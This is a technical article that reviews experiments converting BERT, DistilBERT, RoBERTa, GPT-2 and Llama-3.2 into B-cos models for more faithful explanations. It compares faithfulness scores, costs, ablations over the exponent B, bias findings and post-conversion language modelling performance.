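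For example, if 80% of the positive contribution to "sports" falls on the sports item and 70% of the positive contribution to "science and technology" falls on the other item, the score is 75%. An explanation that is the same for every class, like attention rollout in the image tests, always scores 50% here, the chance level.

Wang and colleagues used the conventional model to select the texts for both kinds of model. This puts the B-cos models at a slight disadvantage, because they may misclassify some of these texts.

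### Results for BERT

The comparison covers six post-hoc methods on a conventionally fine-tuned BERT. Attention weights, Input×Gradient, LIME and Shapley sampling work much as they do for images. The other two are designed for language models. Sequential Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a separate path for each word while holding the other words fixed. DecompX splits every vector inside the model into one part per input token and tracks these parts through the layers.

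The table gives comprehensiveness (Comp) and SeqPG scores. Higher is better for both.

| Explanation | AG News, Comp | IMDB, Comp | HateXplain, Comp | AG News, SeqPG | IMDB, SeqPG | HateXplain, SeqPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24.40 | 26.84 | 27.64 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Input×Gradient | 15.28 | 18.29 | 19.16 | 45.41 | 49.42 | 47.24 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 27.02 | 29.34 | 37.31 | 64.77 | 59.09 | 66.38 |
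| DecompX | 52.16 | 57.94 | 44.86 | 84.48 | 63.27 | 66.76 |
| Shapley sampling | 43.96 | 58.29 | 44.86 | 82.87 | 71.29 | 67.17 |
| LIME | 44.95 | 51.45 | 22.64 | 80.28 | 60.15 | 57.61 |
| B-cos, on B-cos BERT | 64.22 | 74.18 | 59.66 | 87.92 | 70.43 | 77.57 |

On comprehensiveness, the B-cos explanations beat the best post-hoc method by 12 to 16 points on every dataset. The average lead is 14.25 points. (Wang and colleagues give 14.63, which matches the IMDB score in their preprint.)

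B-cos also did better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. On HateXplain, it scored −4.89, compared with 2.43 for the best post-hoc method. Its lead was smaller on AG News (−1.26 compared with 0.06), because a few words are usually enough to identify a news item's topic, so any reasonable ranking does well.

The SeqPG results are less one-sided. B-cos leads by 10 points on HateXplain and 3 on AG News, but on IMDB it scores slightly lower than Shapley sampling (70.43 versus 71.29). With 500 test texts, this is practically a tie, but it doesn't fit the claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful. All the methods scored lower on IMDB than the best method did on AG News, probably because film reviews often mix praise and criticism, so the evidence for a class isn't confined to the matching text.

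### Other models and other explainable models

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but better pretraining. B-cos DistilBERT beat every post-hoc method on all three measures and all three datasets, with a lead of 8 to 13 points in comprehensiveness.

For RoBERTa, the comparison also includes Saloss, a training method intended to make a conventional model easier to explain. It adds a loss term that pulls the model's attention towards words that a separate algorithm rates as important. In the next table, each entry in the first two columns uses the best post-hoc method for that entry.

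| Dataset and measure | Conventional RoBERTa | Saloss RoBERTa | B-cos RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness | 50.00 | 61.46 | 62.47 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 49.24 | 65.50 | 73.87 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 46.94 | 55.80 | 51.33 |
| AG News, SeqPG | 90.38 | 74.20 | 86.63 |
| IMDB, SeqPG | 72.80 | 74.41 | 74.05 |
| HateXplain, SeqPG | 70.16 | 65.63 | 74.01 |

B-cos RoBERTa was best in only three of these six rows, although it had the best sufficiency score on every dataset. On comprehensiveness, a conventional model with Saloss was nearly as good as B-cos RoBERTa for AG News and better for HateXplain. A user could get some of the benefit without changing the architecture, but would have to know in advance which post-hoc method to use. DecompX gave the best Saloss score in five of the six rows, while Input×Gradient on the same models reached a comprehensiveness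 of only 6 to 23.

On HateXplain, Wang and colleagues also tested a model that first selects words as its rationale and then makes a prediction. Its developers had trained it on rationales that people had marked. This model was more accurate than B-cos BERT (80.09% compared with 78.64%), but its rationales scored only 36.11 on comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency score of 16.54 means that the selected words alone often didn't support the prediction. Training on human-marked rationales may teach a model to pick words that look right to people without making its prediction depend on them.

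### How much of the gain comes from the model

Comparing comprehensiveness across two models has the same weakness as the pixel-removal test for vision transformers, because the models may differ in how robust they are to missing words. A random ranking would show how large this effect is, but the classifier tables don't include one.

The February preprint provides a partial check because it also applies the post-hoc methods, except DecompX, to the B-cos models. All the B-cos models in this comparison have B = 1.5.

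| Model and dataset | Best post-hoc method on the B-cos model | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 57.99 (LIME) | 64.22 |
| BERT, IMDB | 70.05 (LIME) | 75.33 |
| BERT, HateXplain | 44.93 (Input×Gradient) | 59.66 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 58.25 (LIME) | 61.93 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 69.96 (LIME) | 75.73 |
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | 44.66 (LIME) | 57.20 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 55.26 (Shapley sampling) | 62.47 |
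| RoBERTa, IMDB | 74.70 (Sequential Integrated Gradients) | 75.15 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | 51.54 (Shapley sampling) | 51.33 |

For BERT, the B-cos explanations lead in comprehensiveness by an average of 14.6 points over the conventional model's best explanations, but by 8.7 over the best other explanations of the same B-cos model. For RoBERTa, the second lead is only 2.5 points, and on two of the datasets it practically disappears. So a good part of the improvement comes from the converted model, either because it is easier to explain or because it is more sensitive to masking. The image networks showed a similar split with Integrated Gradients.

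The best post-hoc method also varies by model. On AG News, LIME scored 57.99 for B-cos BERT and 23.01 for B-cos RoBERTa, while Shapley sampling scored 15.90 and 55.26. Using either method for both models would have given a poor ranking for one of them. The B-cos explanation scored above 62 on both, and this consistency may matter more in practice than its lead over the best post-hoc method.

On B-cos BERT, Input×Gradient scored 26.89 on AG News, 61.74 on IMDB and 44.93 on HateXplain, well below the B-cos contributions on all three datasets. The B-cos contributions therefore better identify the tokens the prediction depends on, probably because a derivative describes the effect of very small changes, whereas masking a word is a large change.

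### The human study

Because these scores don't measure whether people find the explanations readable, Wang and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of 100 texts, 50 from AG News and 50 from HateXplain. For each text, the participants saw the model's prediction and four explanations in random order. One was the B-cos explanation, and the other three came from strong post-hoc methods applied to a conventional BERT. Green marked words that supported the prediction, red marked words that counted against it, and stronger colours meant larger scores.

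The participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on interpretability and agreement. Interpretability meant how easily they could understand the model's reasoning from the explanation, and agreement meant how closely that reasoning matched what a person would think. B-cos explanations had higher average ratings on both measures than each of the three alternatives. All six differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

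The study has some limits. All five participants were master's or doctoral students in computer science or computational linguistics, so they aren't typical of the people who would have to rely on a content filter. The texts were short, under 40 tokens for AG News and under 25 for HateXplain, and a film review of several hundred words would be harder to take in. The participants also compared explanations of two different models. Wang and colleagues chose texts for which both models predicted the same label, but the models may have computed it differently.

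The rating scale favours sparse explanations because its instructions reserve the top interpretability rating for those that highlight "only the most relevant words". The participants could not know which words were most relevant to the model, so they had to judge by which words seemed relevant to them. An explanation that highlighted a few plausible words would therefore rate well even if the model had not relied on those words.

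High agreement isn't always desirable either, because an accurate explanation of a model's mistake may well look unreasonable. The model in the study was wrong on 8% of the AG News texts and 20% of the HateXplain texts. Two of the published B-cos explanations for HateXplain look unreasonable even though the predictions were correct. In one, a placeholder for a username was strong evidence that a post was not toxic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a recurring pattern in the data. In the other, a racial slur counted as evidence for "not toxic", which they describe as a misinterpretation of the word's polarity.

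Ratings show only that participants liked the explanations. A stricter study would test whether the explanations help people understand the model, for example by asking participants to use them to predict how an edit to the text would change the model's answer, or to spot its mistakes.

### Which to train first

The recipe combines conversion and task training, but they can also take place separately. Wang and colleagues compared several options on IMDB.

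| Training | Accuracy on IMDB (%) |
|---|---|
| Conventional BERT, fine-tuned on the task | 94.06 |
| B-cos BERT, direct conversion | 91.00 |
| B-cos BERT from random weights | 88.25 |
| B-cos BERT, 20 epochs of further pretraining, then the task | 92.87 |

Starting from random weights discards everything BERT learned in pretraining, yet accuracy was only 2.75 points lower than with direct conversion. The directly converted model's accuracy is about halfway between that of a B-cos model trained only on the film reviews and that of a fully pretrained conventional model. This suggests that conversion disrupts much of BERT's general knowledge of language and that five epochs of training on film reviews can't fully restore it.

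The last row of the table supports this reading. Before training on the task, Wang and colleagues converted BERT to B-cos form and trained it further to predict masked words, as in BERT's original training. They made 20 passes over 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, a tiny amount of text compared with BERT's original training data. This extra training recovered almost two-thirds of the accuracy lost in direct conversion. It took about four times as many steps as the task training, but a group could reuse the resulting model for other tasks.

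In the preprint, where B was 1.5, further pretraining also improved the explanations. The SeqPG score on IMDB rose from 70.41 with direct conversion to 76.66 with 20 epochs of pretraining. But when the total was fixed at five epochs, every split between pretraining and task training gave a lower SeqPG score and slightly lower accuracy than direct conversion.

The preprint also tested the order that Arya and colleagues used for images, fine-tuning the model on its task first and converting it to B-cos afterwards. The best version reached 90.33% on IMDB, compared with 89.85% for direct conversion, and the SeqPG scores were about the same. Direct conversion reached its best validation result after about 3,700 steps, half as many as conventional fine-tuning, while the task-first versions needed 5,300 to 10,000. Anyone who already has a fine-tuned classifier can therefore convert it with similar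 results, but there is little reason to train a conventional one first.

### The cost of an explanation

Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to explain a text, using 100 IMDB reviews processed one at a time on one H100 GPU. They applied the post-hoc methods to the conventional BERT.

| Explanation | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 0.08 | 2.82 |
| DecompX | 0.76 | 48.38 |
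| LIME | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Shapley sampling | 37.22 | 21.95 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 67.46 | 29.09 |

The slower methods run the model many times. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each review. Shapley sampling used 25 random orders, which takes about 7,500 runs for a review of 300 tokens. Sequential Integrated Gradients needs a separate series of gradient computations for every word. DecompX avoids this repetition, but at each position it stores a vector for every token, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

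At these speeds, explaining a million reviews on one processor would take about 22 hours with B-cos, 9 days with DecompX and 79 days with LIME. A service could therefore store a B-cos explanation with every decision it makes, instead of computing one only when somebody complains. However, the converted model is less accurate, and this affects every text it classifies, including those whose explanations nobody reads.

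## What alignment pressure changes in a text classifier

Converting BERT to B-cos form changes the loss, the biases, the prediction head and the linear layers at the same time, so the overall results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the exponent B. Wang and colleagues undid one change at a time in an ablation on HateXplain. They also tried two other explanation methods, Input×Gradient on the B-cos model and W(x)x on a conventional BERT. Higher is better in every column except sufficiency.

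| Version | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SeqPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 78.64 | 59.66 | −4.89 | 77.57 |
| B = 1 | 78.07 | 57.19 | −2.57 | 70.18 |
| Softmax cross-entropy instead of BCE | 79.00 | 49.22 | −7.91 | 79.21 |
| Biases and head activation kept | 77.65 | 52.23 | −3.80 | 74.30 |
| Input×Gradient on the full model | 78.64 | 44.93 | −0.60 | 53.57 |
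| W(x)x from conventional BERT | 80.77 | 44.92 | 2.80 | 70.20 |

Setting the exponent B to 1 lowers comprehensiveness by 2.5 points, less than keeping the biases and the head activation (7.4 points) or changing the loss (10.4 points).

The exponent B matters most on SeqPG, where setting it to 1 lowers the score by 7.4 points. The B = 1 model scores 70.18 and the conventional BERT scores 70.20, so removing the biases and training with BCE did not improve the score on this test unless B was also above 1.

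These effects are much smaller than in the ResNet-18 that Arya and colleagues converted, where leaving B at 1 and keeping the biases each lowered localisation by more than 40 points. In the text model, keeping the biases lowers SeqPG by only 3.3 points. The text model also had less room to improve, because W(x)x from a conventional BERT already scores 20 points above chance.

### The loss and the derivative

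The comparison between the two losses is ambiguous. Softmax cross-entropy gives much lower comprehensiveness than BCE but is better in the other three columns. If a model's probabilities react less to masking, both masking scores drop, which counts as worse comprehensiveness and better sufficiency. The table shows this pattern, so BCE may have made the model more sensitive to missing words without improving how it ranks them. BCE also has no advantage on SeqPG, which doesn't mask anything.

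The Input×Gradient row is easier to interpret because it uses the same trained model as the first row. Replacing W(x) with the derivative lowers comprehensiveness by almost 15 points and brings SeqPG close to the chance level of 50%. But besides the cosine factors, W(x) also holds constant the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the GELU gates.

In conventional BERT, which has no cosine factors, W(x)x scored 44.92 on comprehensiveness and 70.20 on SeqPG, compared with 19.16 and 47.24 for Input×Gradient. The gap is wider than in the B-cos model on comprehensiveness and about the same on SeqPG, so much of W(x)x's advantage must come from freezing the parts that every transformer has.

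On HateXplain, the best post-hoc methods for conventional BERT reached 44.86 on comprehensiveness and 67.17 on SeqPG. W(x)x from the same kind of model, shown in the last row, does at least as well on both, although it ignores the biases. Anyone with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT could therefore try it without converting the model or losing accuracy. However, the contributions would not add up to the class score, and Wang and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable when the prediction head kept its activation function.

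### Raising B from 1 to 2.5

Wang and colleagues also trained B-cos BERT on HateXplain at seven values of B, with three runs each. The last column gives entropy, which measures how widely an explanation spreads over the tokens.

| B | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SeqPG | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.57 | 55.09 | −4.25 | 69.75 | 3.09 |
| 1.25 | 79.23 | 58.99 | −5.71 | 77.26 | 2.79 |
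| 1.5 | 78.10 | 59.64 | −5.47 | 77.79 | 2.58 |
| 1.75 | 77.41 | 59.23 | −5.84 | 77.67 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 77.48 | 54.44 | −6.69 | 76.79 | 2.28 |
| 2.25 | 70.44 | 35.80 | −7.23 | 76.68 | 1.98 |
| 2.5 | 73.55 | 27.11 | −5.47 | 77.25 | 1.89 |

The B = 1 model scores 55.09 on comprehensiveness in this table but 57.19 in the ablation, so scores can differ by about two points without any change in the design. Raising B from 1 to 1.5 adds 4.6 points in this table, compared with 2.5 in the ablation. Even the larger gain is smaller than the effect of the loss or the architecture.

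Accuracy is highest at B = 1.25. Wang and colleagues attribute the small initial gain to the extra non-linearity and the decline at higher B to reduced flexibility. Above B = 2, accuracy falls to between 70% and 74%. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, by contrast, even the network with B = 2.5 lost only about one percentage point.

Nearly all of the improvement in SeqPG comes from the first increase in B, from 1 to 1.25. Wang and colleagues write that SeqPG also declines at high B, but the drop from its peak is at most about a point. They add that the score becomes numerically unstable when an explanation credits only one of the two joined texts, because the other class then has almost no positive contribution to divide by.

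Explanations also become steadily sparser as B increases. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the explanations at B = 1 are about as spread out as equal scores on 22 tokens. That number falls to 13 at B = 1.5 and 7 at B = 2.5.

Part of this comes from how B-cos layers interact with GELU. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large B tunes some weights so closely to particular patterns that they match other inputs very poorly. Some of the layer's outputs then become strongly negative. GELU multiplies these outputs by a gate close to zero, which removes the tokens that produced them from the explanation.

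### Why comprehensiveness collapses

In images, explanation scores kept rising with B, but in text, comprehensiveness peaked around B = 1.5 and then fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity. Comprehensiveness depends on ranking the tokens, and if most tokens score near zero, their order is close to arbitrary.

The difference between text and images also depends partly on the measure. The image sweep used the grid pointing game, which needs no ranking, and scores on its text counterpart, SeqPG, hardly decline. The difference may therefore be smaller than it appears from the comprehensiveness scores.

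Sparsity also can't be the whole explanation. If a model based its prediction on three words, masking them would lower the probability sharply, so comprehensiveness would be high, and the ranking of the other tokens would hardly matter. A score of 27.11 means the model usually keeps much of its confidence after its top-ranked words are masked.

One likely reason is that the model defaults to one label. About 60% of the posts in HateXplain are toxic, and Wang and colleagues found that the B = 2.5 model predicts "toxic" substantially more often than the models with a smaller B. A model biased towards one label will often keep predicting it after the words are masked. The test also never masks the start marker, which receives more credit at B = 2.5.

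### Choosing B

Wang and colleagues recommend setting B between 1 and 2. Within that range, they suggest a smaller B for complex tasks with varied language, such as classifying online forum posts, because it leaves the model more flexible. A larger B can improve the explanations in other tasks. If the training data may contain social biases, they advise a smaller B together with separate measures against bias.

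HateXplain's posts are informal and its labels reflect prejudice, which are two of the reasons given for using a small B, but the main experiments use B = 1.5. According to the sweep, B = 1.25 would have lowered comprehensiveness and SeqPG by only about half a point each and raised accuracy by about a point.

### Majority labels and marker tokens

The tendency to predict "toxic" at B = 2.5 lowers the model's class-balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. The model's explanations also assign larger contributions to the start marker and the end separator, which carry no information about a text's content. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the label distribution. They did not see this label bias on AG News or IMDB, whose classes are balanced.

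The two findings are probably connected. An ordinary classifier can use the bias of its last layer to store the fact that most posts are toxic. A B-cos model has no biases, but the two markers appear in every text, so their contributions can serve the same purpose. In FaCT, the concept-based B-cos model described earlier, the concepts that were active in every image behaved similarly. A model without biases can therefore still have a default answer, but the default is visible as a contribution from tokens that carry no meaning.

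### The word "black"

Wang and colleagues then looked for shortcuts based on single words. They counted how often each model classified test posts containing the word "black" as toxic.

| Source of the label | Posts with "black" labelled toxic (%) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 49.02 |
| Conventional BERT | 52.94 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1 | 59.80 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 56.86 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 2.5 | 73.53 |

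All the models predict "toxic" too often for these posts, and the B-cos models do so more often than the conventional one. The rate is already higher at B = 1, so conversion raises it even without added alignment pressure.

The evidence for this effect is weak, however. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 102 posts. If that is the sample size, the conventional model differs from the B = 1 model by only seven posts and from the B = 1.5 model by four. The jump at B = 2.5 would be 21 posts, which is unlikely to be chance. But that model predicts "toxic" more often in general, so some of the increase may be unrelated to the word "black".

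One post provides a more direct test of the word "blacks". Its writer complained that America is racist because of what people there believe about the intelligence of different groups. The annotators labelled the post not toxic, but all three B-cos models classified it as toxic. Wang and colleagues then changed "blacks" to "whites" and ran the models again.

| B | Probability of "toxic" (%) | After the change (%) |
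|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.93 | 53.91 |
| 1.5 | 92.54 | 8.93 |
| 2.5 | 99.70 | 6.84 |

The change lowers the probability by 16 points at B = 1 and by 84 points at B = 1.5, the value used in the main experiments. This single chosen example shows how strongly one word can determine a prediction at a moderate B, but the overall rates don't show the same jump between B = 1 and B = 1.5.

In the same example, the explanations assigned most of the credit to "blacks", which would have given a reader good reason to suspect a shortcut. Changing the word confirmed it. Wang and colleagues defend their method by arguing that although conversion may amplify shortcuts, readable contributions make them easier to find and can be used to guide the model away from them. They did not test the second claim on their own models.

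### Guiding image models with their explanations

The evidence they cite comes from images. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained image classifiers to base their predictions on the object instead of its surroundings. For example, a classifier may learn to treat a person as evidence for a bicycle because the two often appear together. An annotator draws a box around each bicycle, and training then minimises

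loss = classification loss − λ × (positive contribution inside the box / all positive contribution)

λ sets how much the location of the contributions counts. The second term doesn't specify which parts of the box the model should use, so the model can ignore any background inside it. Partly for this reason, boxes up to 50% too large made almost no difference to the B-cos models.

B-cos networks gave the best results when the researchers guided pixel-level explanations. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, a B-cos ResNet-50 placed 71.7% of its positive contribution inside the objects' bounding boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. The best result for a conventional ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. Using boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised a B-cos model's share by up to 23 percentage points and lowered its F1 score by 0.3 points.

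A higher share doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the background, because training optimised that share directly. A better test is whether the model still works when the background is misleading. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a constructed dataset in which every landbird in the training images appears against land and every waterbird against water. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

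Guidance with boxes on 1% of the training images raised a B-cos model's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and its overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. Guidance therefore reduced the model's reliance on the background, but the model still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land. When the task was to recognise the background and ignore the bird, guidance raised overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%.

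On ordinary photographs, making explanations more focused usually reduced accuracy somewhat. An object's surroundings are as informative in the test images as in the training images, so a model that doesn't use them loses useful evidence.

A similar penalty in a text classifier could bring the contribution of a word such as "black" close to zero while the word still affects the output through the attention weights. Contributions don't include that effect, but swapping the word and rerunning the model would reveal it.

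### A later test on hate speech

Four of the five B-cos LM researchers later worked on *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether explanations help to find and reduce bias in text. The study tested 16 variants of post-hoc explanation on hate speech detection, using conventional BERT and RoBERTa models and three larger language models. It did not include a B-cos model, so its results are only indirect evidence about B-cos explanations.

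They measured unfairness by changing the group a post mentions, for instance from black to white, and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether this change was larger when an explanation gave the group's name a high score. For racial bias in BERT, the correlation was 0.62 for attention weights and 0.66 for the best version of occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect. Explanations can therefore be used to flag individual predictions that are likely to be biased.

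The explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group names in a validation set and measuring the changes.

The fairness study also penalized the scores of group names during training, much as Rao and colleagues had done with backgrounds. The penalties generally reduced bias with little loss of accuracy, but not on every measure. With a penalty based on one version of Integrated Gradients, the difference in BERT's false negative rate between posts about black and white people shrank from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while the difference in false positive rate grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. The training also made some explanations worse at revealing the remaining bias, especially attention weights in models trained with a penalty on attention.

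High faithfulness scores did not predict success in detecting bias. For BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness, but its correlation was only 0.40. Attention weights had a much higher correlation, though their comprehensiveness was less than a third of DecompX's. The higher comprehensiveness of B-cos models is therefore weak evidence that they would expose unfair predictions.

Input×Gradient's correlation also depended on how the researchers combined the products across a token's embedding. It was 0.49 when they took the length of the vector of products, but 0.30 when they averaged the signed products. B-cos contributions sum signed products, which ranks tokens the same way as averaging them. A B-cos model may get the signs right more often, but nobody appears to have tested this.

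A small study with six annotators and 48 posts gave a similar result. The annotators used the explanations to rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. They found the length version of Input×Gradient easiest to interpret, rating it 3.2 out of 5 on average, but their bias ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured unfairness. They rated attention weights least interpretable, at 2.3, but the correlation was 0.40. Explanations that are easy to read may therefore do little to help people notice biased predictions.

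### Contributions in "not good"

Wang and colleagues recommend B-cos explanations for tasks such as sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, where particular words supply the evidence. They expect the explanations to be less informative when a task requires several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge, as in fact-checking.

Even in sentiment analysis, the meaning of a phrase doesn't always divide neatly among its words. In B-cos language models, the total contribution of "not good" tends to fit its meaning, for example by being negative for the positive class. But the contributions of the individual words vary with context, and "good" sometimes contributes positively and sometimes negatively, even when the overall sentiment is the same.

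Suppose "not good" contributes −1 to the score for positive sentiment in two reviews. In one, "not" could contribute −1.5 and "good" 0.5. In the other, "not" could contribute −0.2 and "good" −0.8. Both sums are exact, but a reader who looked only at "good" would draw opposite conclusions from the two reviews about how the model treats the word. Wang and colleagues report similar problems with other explanation methods and see them as a general limit of scoring one token at a time.

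## Converting text generators: GPT-2 and Llama-3.2

A BERT classifier processes a whole text and outputs a few class scores. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released in 2024, predict the next token from the tokens before it. They generate text by appending the predicted token to the text and predicting again. For each prediction, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2.

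A B-cos version of such a model can split any of these logits into contributions from the earlier tokens, just as it would a class score. Wang and colleagues converted Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and describe the work as a first exploration.

### A milder conversion

The conversion removes the biases and replaces linear layers with B-cos layers, as it does for the classifiers, but the exponent, output layer and loss differ.

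Wang and colleagues set B to only 1.1, which fits their advice to use a small B when the language is varied. At this value the units are nearly linear. If the cosine between an input and the weights is 0.1, the unit multiplies their dot product by 0.79, compared with 0.32 at B = 1.5 and 0.1 at B = 2.

The output layer stays linear because it shares its weights with the embeddings. Both models store one vector per token and use it both to represent the token in the input and to compute its logit, which is the dot product of that vector with the network's final vector. With a standard B-cos output layer, the lengths of the stored vectors would still affect the input but not the logits. The linear layer has no bias, so it doesn't break the exact sum.

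It does affect the choice of loss. BCE keeps falling as the correct logit grows, and a linear layer can raise that logit by lengthening its weights instead of aligning them. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for using ordinary softmax cross-entropy when they pretrained B-cos BERT further, and they used the same loss for the generators. But longer weights can also lower softmax cross-entropy by widening the gaps between logits, which weakens this argument.

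The converted models then trained for one pass over sentences from OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

| Model | Sentences | Sentences per update | Maximum tokens per sentence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 500,000 | 16 | 512 | 31,250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4,000,000 | 128 | 1,024 | 31,250 |

Llama therefore saw at most about 4.1 billion tokens during conversion, a tiny fraction of the trillions in its original training.

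### Why one token and not another

The contributions to a single next-token logit are often uninformative, because much of the context supports many possible words. Wang and colleagues therefore compute contrastive contributions, which explain why the model preferred one token (the target) to another (the foil). They subtract each context token's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's logit, as in the difference maps for two image classes.

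One of their examples comes from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. After "Katherine can't help", the target is "herself" and the foil is "himself". Suppose each word is one token and the contributions are as follows.

| Token | To "herself" | To "himself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| can't | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| help | 3.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
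| Total | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

"Help" contributes most to both words, perhaps because a reflexive pronoun often follows it. Only the difference shows that "Katherine" decides between them.

The total also has a direct meaning in terms of probability. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels when we compare two tokens:

log(p(target) / p(foil)) = logit(target) − logit(foil) = sum of the contrastive contributions

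Here the total of 1.5 means that "herself" is about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as likely as "himself". The contributions to a single logit don't determine a probability, because the probability also depends on all the other logits.

Subtraction also cancels any pattern shared by all the output weights. Gairola and colleagues showed that such a pattern can distort the explanation of a single class.

The second kind of example tests indirect object identification (IOI), which means working out who receives something. One text reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The target is "Juana", the foil is "Kristi", and the expected evidence is the earlier mention of "Juana".

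Test sets like these supply the foil, but someone who wants to explain freely generated text has to choose a foil from the whole vocabulary, and the choice changes the explanation. If the foil for "herself" were "laughing", the name might contribute much less. A long answer also needs a separate explanation for each generated token, and many of the contributions would come from words the model had written.

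### Language ability after conversion

Wang and colleagues report perplexity on 10,000 held-out OpenWebText sentences. It was 3.10 for the original GPT-2 and 3.04 for the B-cos version. For Llama-3.2, it was 2.51 for the original and 2.64 for the B-cos version.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. A perplexity of 3.10 would be implausibly low for GPT-2 small, so the numbers are almost certainly losses, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured a loss of 3.1006 for the original GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. The Llama figures come from the same column, so they are presumably losses too. The table converts all four to perplexities.

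| Model | Original loss | B-cos loss | Original perplexity | B-cos perplexity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.10 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 20.9 | −6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.51 | 2.64 | 12.3 | 14.0 | +14% |

If the column really showed perplexities, Llama's would have risen by only 5%.

The apparent improvement in GPT-2 doesn't show that B-cos layers help, because the B-cos model was trained on OpenWebText just before the test, and Wang and colleagues mention no such extra training for the original. That training can lower the loss without B-cos layers. In a study of how to remove normalisation layers, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-2 small on OpenWebText for 300 steps as a control, and its loss fell to 3.01. A similar control reached 2.966 in an earlier paper by one of them, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024).

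The B-cos model's loss is about 0.03 to 0.07 nats higher than that of these controls, or 3% to 8% higher in perplexity. This is a rough estimate because the test sentences and the amount of training differed, but it would still be a modest drop in performance. According to an estimate in the 2024 paper, a difference of 0.05 nats corresponds to shrinking GPT-2 from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

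Llama has no similar control. More training on OpenWebText would probably have lowered the original model's loss there too, so the 14% increase may understate how much conversion worsens performance.

Testing a model on the same kind of text it was trained on can also miss a decline in performance on other text. When Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-2 Large on OpenWebText, its loss on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, rose from 2.53 to 2.62. Llama can write code and several languages other than English, and the OpenWebText result is weak evidence of whether it kept those abilities after conversion.

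Wang and colleagues also measured how much more probability each model assigns to the target than to the foil. On the IOI sentences, the average gap after conversion fell slightly for GPT-2, from 0.335 to 0.327, and rose for Llama, from 0.465 to 0.502. On BLiMP, the average gap over nine types of sentence pair was about 0.006 for all four models. Such small gaps are unsurprising, since many other words could come next.

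Conversion therefore seems to have preserved these preferences on average, though not for every grammatical pattern. For nouns with irregular plurals, as in "these analyses", GPT-2's gap fell from 0.0021 to 0.0006. An average gap doesn't measure how often the model prefers the correct word, because a few confident predictions can outweigh many small errors.

### Agreement with the expected evidence

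In both datasets, grammar or the story determines which earlier word the choice should depend on. To test an explanation, Wang and colleagues rank the tokens by their contrastive scores, find the rank of the expected word and take its reciprocal. The average over all examples is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the expected word always ranks first. If the expected word ranks first, second and fourth in three sentences, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58.

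The B-cos contributions were compared with explanations of the original models from four other methods. Gradient norm scores a token by the size of the derivative. Occlusion replaces each token in turn with a padding token and measures the change in the prediction. Logit and ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, trace the score back through the network's layers to the tokens.

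| Explanation | BLiMP, GPT-2 | BLiMP, Llama | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 0.7561 | 0.6969 | 1.0 | 0.9913 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.7391 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Logit | 0.7307 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.6365 | 0.6201 | 0.8517 | 0.4767 |
| Gradient norm | 0.5465 | 0.5504 | 0.8599 | 0.3637 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.4750 | 0.5303 | 0.1112 | 0.1034 |
| Random ranking | 0.5130 | 0.5132 | 0.2360 | 0.2328 |

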